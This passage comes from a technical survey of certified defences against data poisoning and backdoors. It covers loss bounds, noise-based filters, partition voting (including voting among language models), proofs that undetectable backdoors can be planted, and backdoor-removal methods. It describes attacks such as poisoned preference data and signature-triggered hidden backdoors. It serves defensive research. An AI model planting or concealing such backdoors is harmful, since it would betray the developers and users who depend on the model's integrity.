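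The sum covers the clean samples, and the last term is the worst loss that any sample accepted by the filter could cause. The bound holds because training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the clean samples and surviving poisons together, so its total can't be higher than that of $\theta$. Each surviving poison adds at most this worst loss to the total for $\theta$. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean samples alone can't exceed its total.

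In an invented example, a candidate model has an average loss of 0.02 on the clean samples and a loss of at most 0.2 on any sample that passes the filter. If the attacker adds 30% poison, the bound on the average loss is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08. With the loss that Steinhardt and colleagues used, every misclassified sample has a loss of at least 1, so an average loss of 0.08 means an error rate of at most 8%. A tighter filter that lowered the maximum loss to 0.1 would lower the bound on the error rate to 5%.

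The bound is approximate because it assumes that the clean training data is representative of the data the model will later be used on, and that the filter doesn't remove clean samples that matter. The proof also requires a convex loss, which rules out neural networks trained in the ordinary way. Developers need clean data to compute the bound, so they can use it to judge a filter at the design stage but not to certify a model trained on data of unknown quality.

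Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true centre of each class, an unrealistic advantage. With 30% poison, they certified an error rate of at most 7% for distinguishing the digit 1 from 7, and at most 10% for distinguishing dogs from fish. None of the attacks they tried pushed the error above 4%. Film reviews were much harder to protect. With only 3% poison, an attack raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the filter. The reviews contained almost 90,000 different words, most of them irrelevant to the verdict, so the attacker had many ways to build harmful reviews that looked normal.

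They then made the filter estimate the class centres from the poisoned data, as a real filter must. With up to 5% poison, the digits were still safe. With 30%, the attacker could shift the centres enough to raise the error from 1% to 40% on digits and from 1% to 22% on dogs and fish. The 7% certificate is therefore of little use for judging a filter that has to learn from the data it screens.

Later work drops the filter and bounds the effect of poisoned data on training itself. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) tracks the range of values a model's parameters could take after each training step, whatever the attacker does within set limits. The guarantee is valid but can be far too pessimistic. According to *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026), such bounds can become useless within a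 few training steps, especially with more than two classes.

In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) avoided pessimistic estimates of the damage by writing the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Solving it gives the worst possible attack and the exact damage it does. So far this works only for small linear models, and each certificate holds for one fixed starting point and one order of the data. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) covers an attacker who watches the training and adjusts the poison as it proceeds, again for simple models such as linear classifiers.

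### Guarantees about the filter itself

A certificate can also cover the filter's recall and false positive rate. The RPP filter of Lin and colleagues trains a model briefly on the suspect data, adds random noise to each image and measures how much the prediction moves:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \max_c \left| p_c(x) - p_c(x + e_j) \right|$$

Here $p_c(x)$ is the probability of class $c$, and $e_1$ to $e_J$ are the random disturbances. Like STRIP, the filter relies on a trigger keeping the prediction stable, so it flags low scores. If a stop sign has a trigger and noise lowers its probability of "speed limit" from 0.98 to 0.97, the image scores about 0.01. A clean sign whose probability falls from 0.90 to 0.70 scores 0.20.

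The filter sets its threshold from trusted clean images, using the same conformal method that ConfGuard uses for its ranges. With 99 trusted images, a new clean image has a 5% chance of scoring no higher than the fifth-lowest of them. This false positive guarantee depends on the trusted images resembling the clean images in the suspect data. The two groups may differ because the model has trained on the suspect images but not on the trusted ones, and images it has trained on could look more stable. Lin and colleagues also derive a condition under which the filter is certain to detect a backdoored sample.

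*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) gives a simpler guarantee. If a filter misses each of $n$ independent poisons with a probability of at most $\alpha$, its recall falls more than $t$ below $1-\alpha$ with a probability of at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. With a miss probability of 5% and 500 poisons, the probability that recall falls below 90% is at most $e^{-2.5}$, or about 8.2%.

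The theorem's weakness is its assumptions. It takes the filter's miss probability as given, but an attacker will try to raise it. Attackers also tend to design their poisons together, so the poisons are unlikely to be independent. According to the paper, even a good split of the data does not guarantee a low attack success rate or high clean accuracy after training.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

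Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a way to get a guarantee for neural networks without identifying any poison:

1. A hash function assigns each training sample to one of $k$ parts. The assignment depends only on the sample itself, so adding one sample can't move the others.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
3. All $k$ models classify a new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

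Adding or deleting a training sample changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If $n_1$ is the number of votes for the winner and $n_2$ the number for the runner-up, the prediction is safe against

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

additions or deletions, where the brackets mean rounding down. (If a tie would go to the runner-up, the developer first adds one to $n_2$.) The difference is divided by two because every vote that changes sides takes one from the winner and gives one to the rival.

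Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph of a stop sign. The margin is 31 − 14 = 17, so $\rho$ is 8.

| Models the attacker controls | Stop | Speed limit | Warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 14 | 5 | Stop |
| 8 | 23 | 22 | 5 | Stop |
| 9 | 22 | 23 | 5 | Speed limit |

Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the new version may land in a different part. The prediction is therefore safe against eight added samples or four altered ones. The proof also covers removing samples, so if a developer's data already contains eight added poisons, the models would have given the same answer without them.

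The guarantee lowers accuracy because each model is trained on only a fraction of the data. The next table gives the largest number of changes for which at least half of the test images are still guaranteed a correct prediction.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Additions or deletions | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
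| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| German road signs | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| German road signs | 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 55.9% |

Small models can learn digits from a few dozen examples, so the combined vote of thousands of them can still be accurate. On CIFAR-10, splitting the data into 250 parts leaves each model with 200 images and an accuracy of only 35%, while an ordinary network exceeds 90%. The nine certified additions are also far fewer than the 250 poisoned images Tran and colleagues used to plant backdoors in the same dataset.

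The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn from all the images without their labels and needs its separate part of the data only for the last step. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 models on CIFAR-10 and certified robustness to 392 flipped labels, with a clean accuracy of 89.0%.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against backdoors with triggers, provided that the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtained stronger guarantees by reusing each sample to train several models. There may not be much more to gain in general, because if a conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, voting with the most data-efficient learner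 is already within a constant factor of the best robustness that any method can achieve.

A developer can certify more robustness from a given set of models by examining each one more closely. The formula for $\rho$ assumes that one changed sample is enough to control a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculated how many flipped labels each model can withstand. With ten models on CIFAR-10, they certified a median of 219 flips, although the ordinary formula could never certify more than five. With 1,000 models of the same kind, the median was 173, so splitting the data finely may be unnecessary when the individual models are robust. Both medians are below Levine and Feizi's 392, which came from a different kind of model. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' calculation is also exact only for infinitely wide networks.

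### Voting with language models

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and a change to one token affects all later ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended voting to this case. It distinguishes a guarantee that the answer will not change at all from a guarantee that it will not become a particular harmful answer. The second is often more useful, because many changes of wording are harmless.

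One experiment used a vote among 500 copies of a small language model, each fine-tuned on 100 of 50,000 examples to choose software tools. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the system call a different valid tool. The vote picked the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. On one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single copy. Running all the copies in parallel would remove the delay but would not reduce the total computation. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so the guarantee does not cover poisoned pretraining data.

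Longer answers are harder to protect. With 20 copies of a model trained on human preferences, the part of the answer guaranteed not to change was about six tokens long if the attacker changed one example, and half a token on average if the attacker changed nine.

Measured protection was much stronger than the proof guarantees. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models mention a chosen name, such as a company. At that rate, all 20 parts of the data would normally contain poison, and the certificate gives no guarantee. Voting still reduced the attack success rate in all 24 comparisons. The rate ranged from 1.3% to 48.9% for a single model and was at most 5.7% with voting, possibly because each copy trains on only a twentieth of the poisons, which may be too few to teach it the behaviour. Ghitu and Wicker did not try to certify protection against triggers and list triggered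 backdoors as an open problem.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A planted pattern can look just like a natural one, as in Khaddaj and colleagues' example of cats with hats, and this limits what any filter can catch. Researchers usually respond by stating an assumption about the data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues make one about the strength of the trigger, while Steinhardt and colleagues assume that poisons must fit inside a known region.

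Voting avoids the problem differently, because it needs only a limit on the number of changed samples. If someone adds eight photographs of cats with hats, they can't overturn a wide enough margin, whether or not the person meant harm. But voting doesn't help against a misleading pattern that is common in the data. If tennis balls appear in thousands of photographs, every model will learn to rely on them.

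Cryptography sets a more severe limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest contractor hired to train a model can add a backdoor that responds to a digital signature hidden in small changes to the input. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. A tester who can query the model but can't forge signatures has practically no chance of finding any input on which it differs from an honestly trained model. For certain simple kinds of network, even a tester who can read all the parameters provably can't distinguish a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. These proofs rely on standard assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

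The proof applies when a contractor controls the whole training process, whereas most attackers in this literature can only add or alter samples. It does not apply to a developer who trains the model in-house. Even when the proof applies, a prediction guard with independent evidence may catch the wrong answer that the model gives when the contractor triggers the backdoor.

A developer can also sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without detecting the backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) for tasks whose correct answers follow a sufficiently simple rule. For example, suppose the correct output is always three times the input, but a backdoor makes the model answer 100 for the input 7. The developer picks a random number, say 5, and asks the model about 12 (7 + 5) and 5. The model answers 36 and 15, and the difference is 21, the correct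 answer for 7. The attacker can't prepare for this because the model never receives the input 7, and the developer never learns whether there was a backdoor. The method needs a task with a known mathematical structure, which recognising road signs does not have.

More practical removal methods have no such proof, but they did better than most of the guards in Abad and colleagues' tests. Neural attention distillation retrains the suspect model on a small clean dataset, guided by a second model. PDB plants the developer's own harmless backdoor, which overrides the attacker's. On CIFAR-100 with 5% poison, the attack success rate was 20.5% with distillation and 22.0% with PDB, compared with 78% or more for four of the five guards. Clean accuracy was about 62% with either method under attack. Even without an attack it was 68% with distillation and 72% with PDB, below the 80% of undefended models.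 On ImageNet-1K, distillation reduced clean accuracy to 0.1%, and PDB did not finish in the time allowed.
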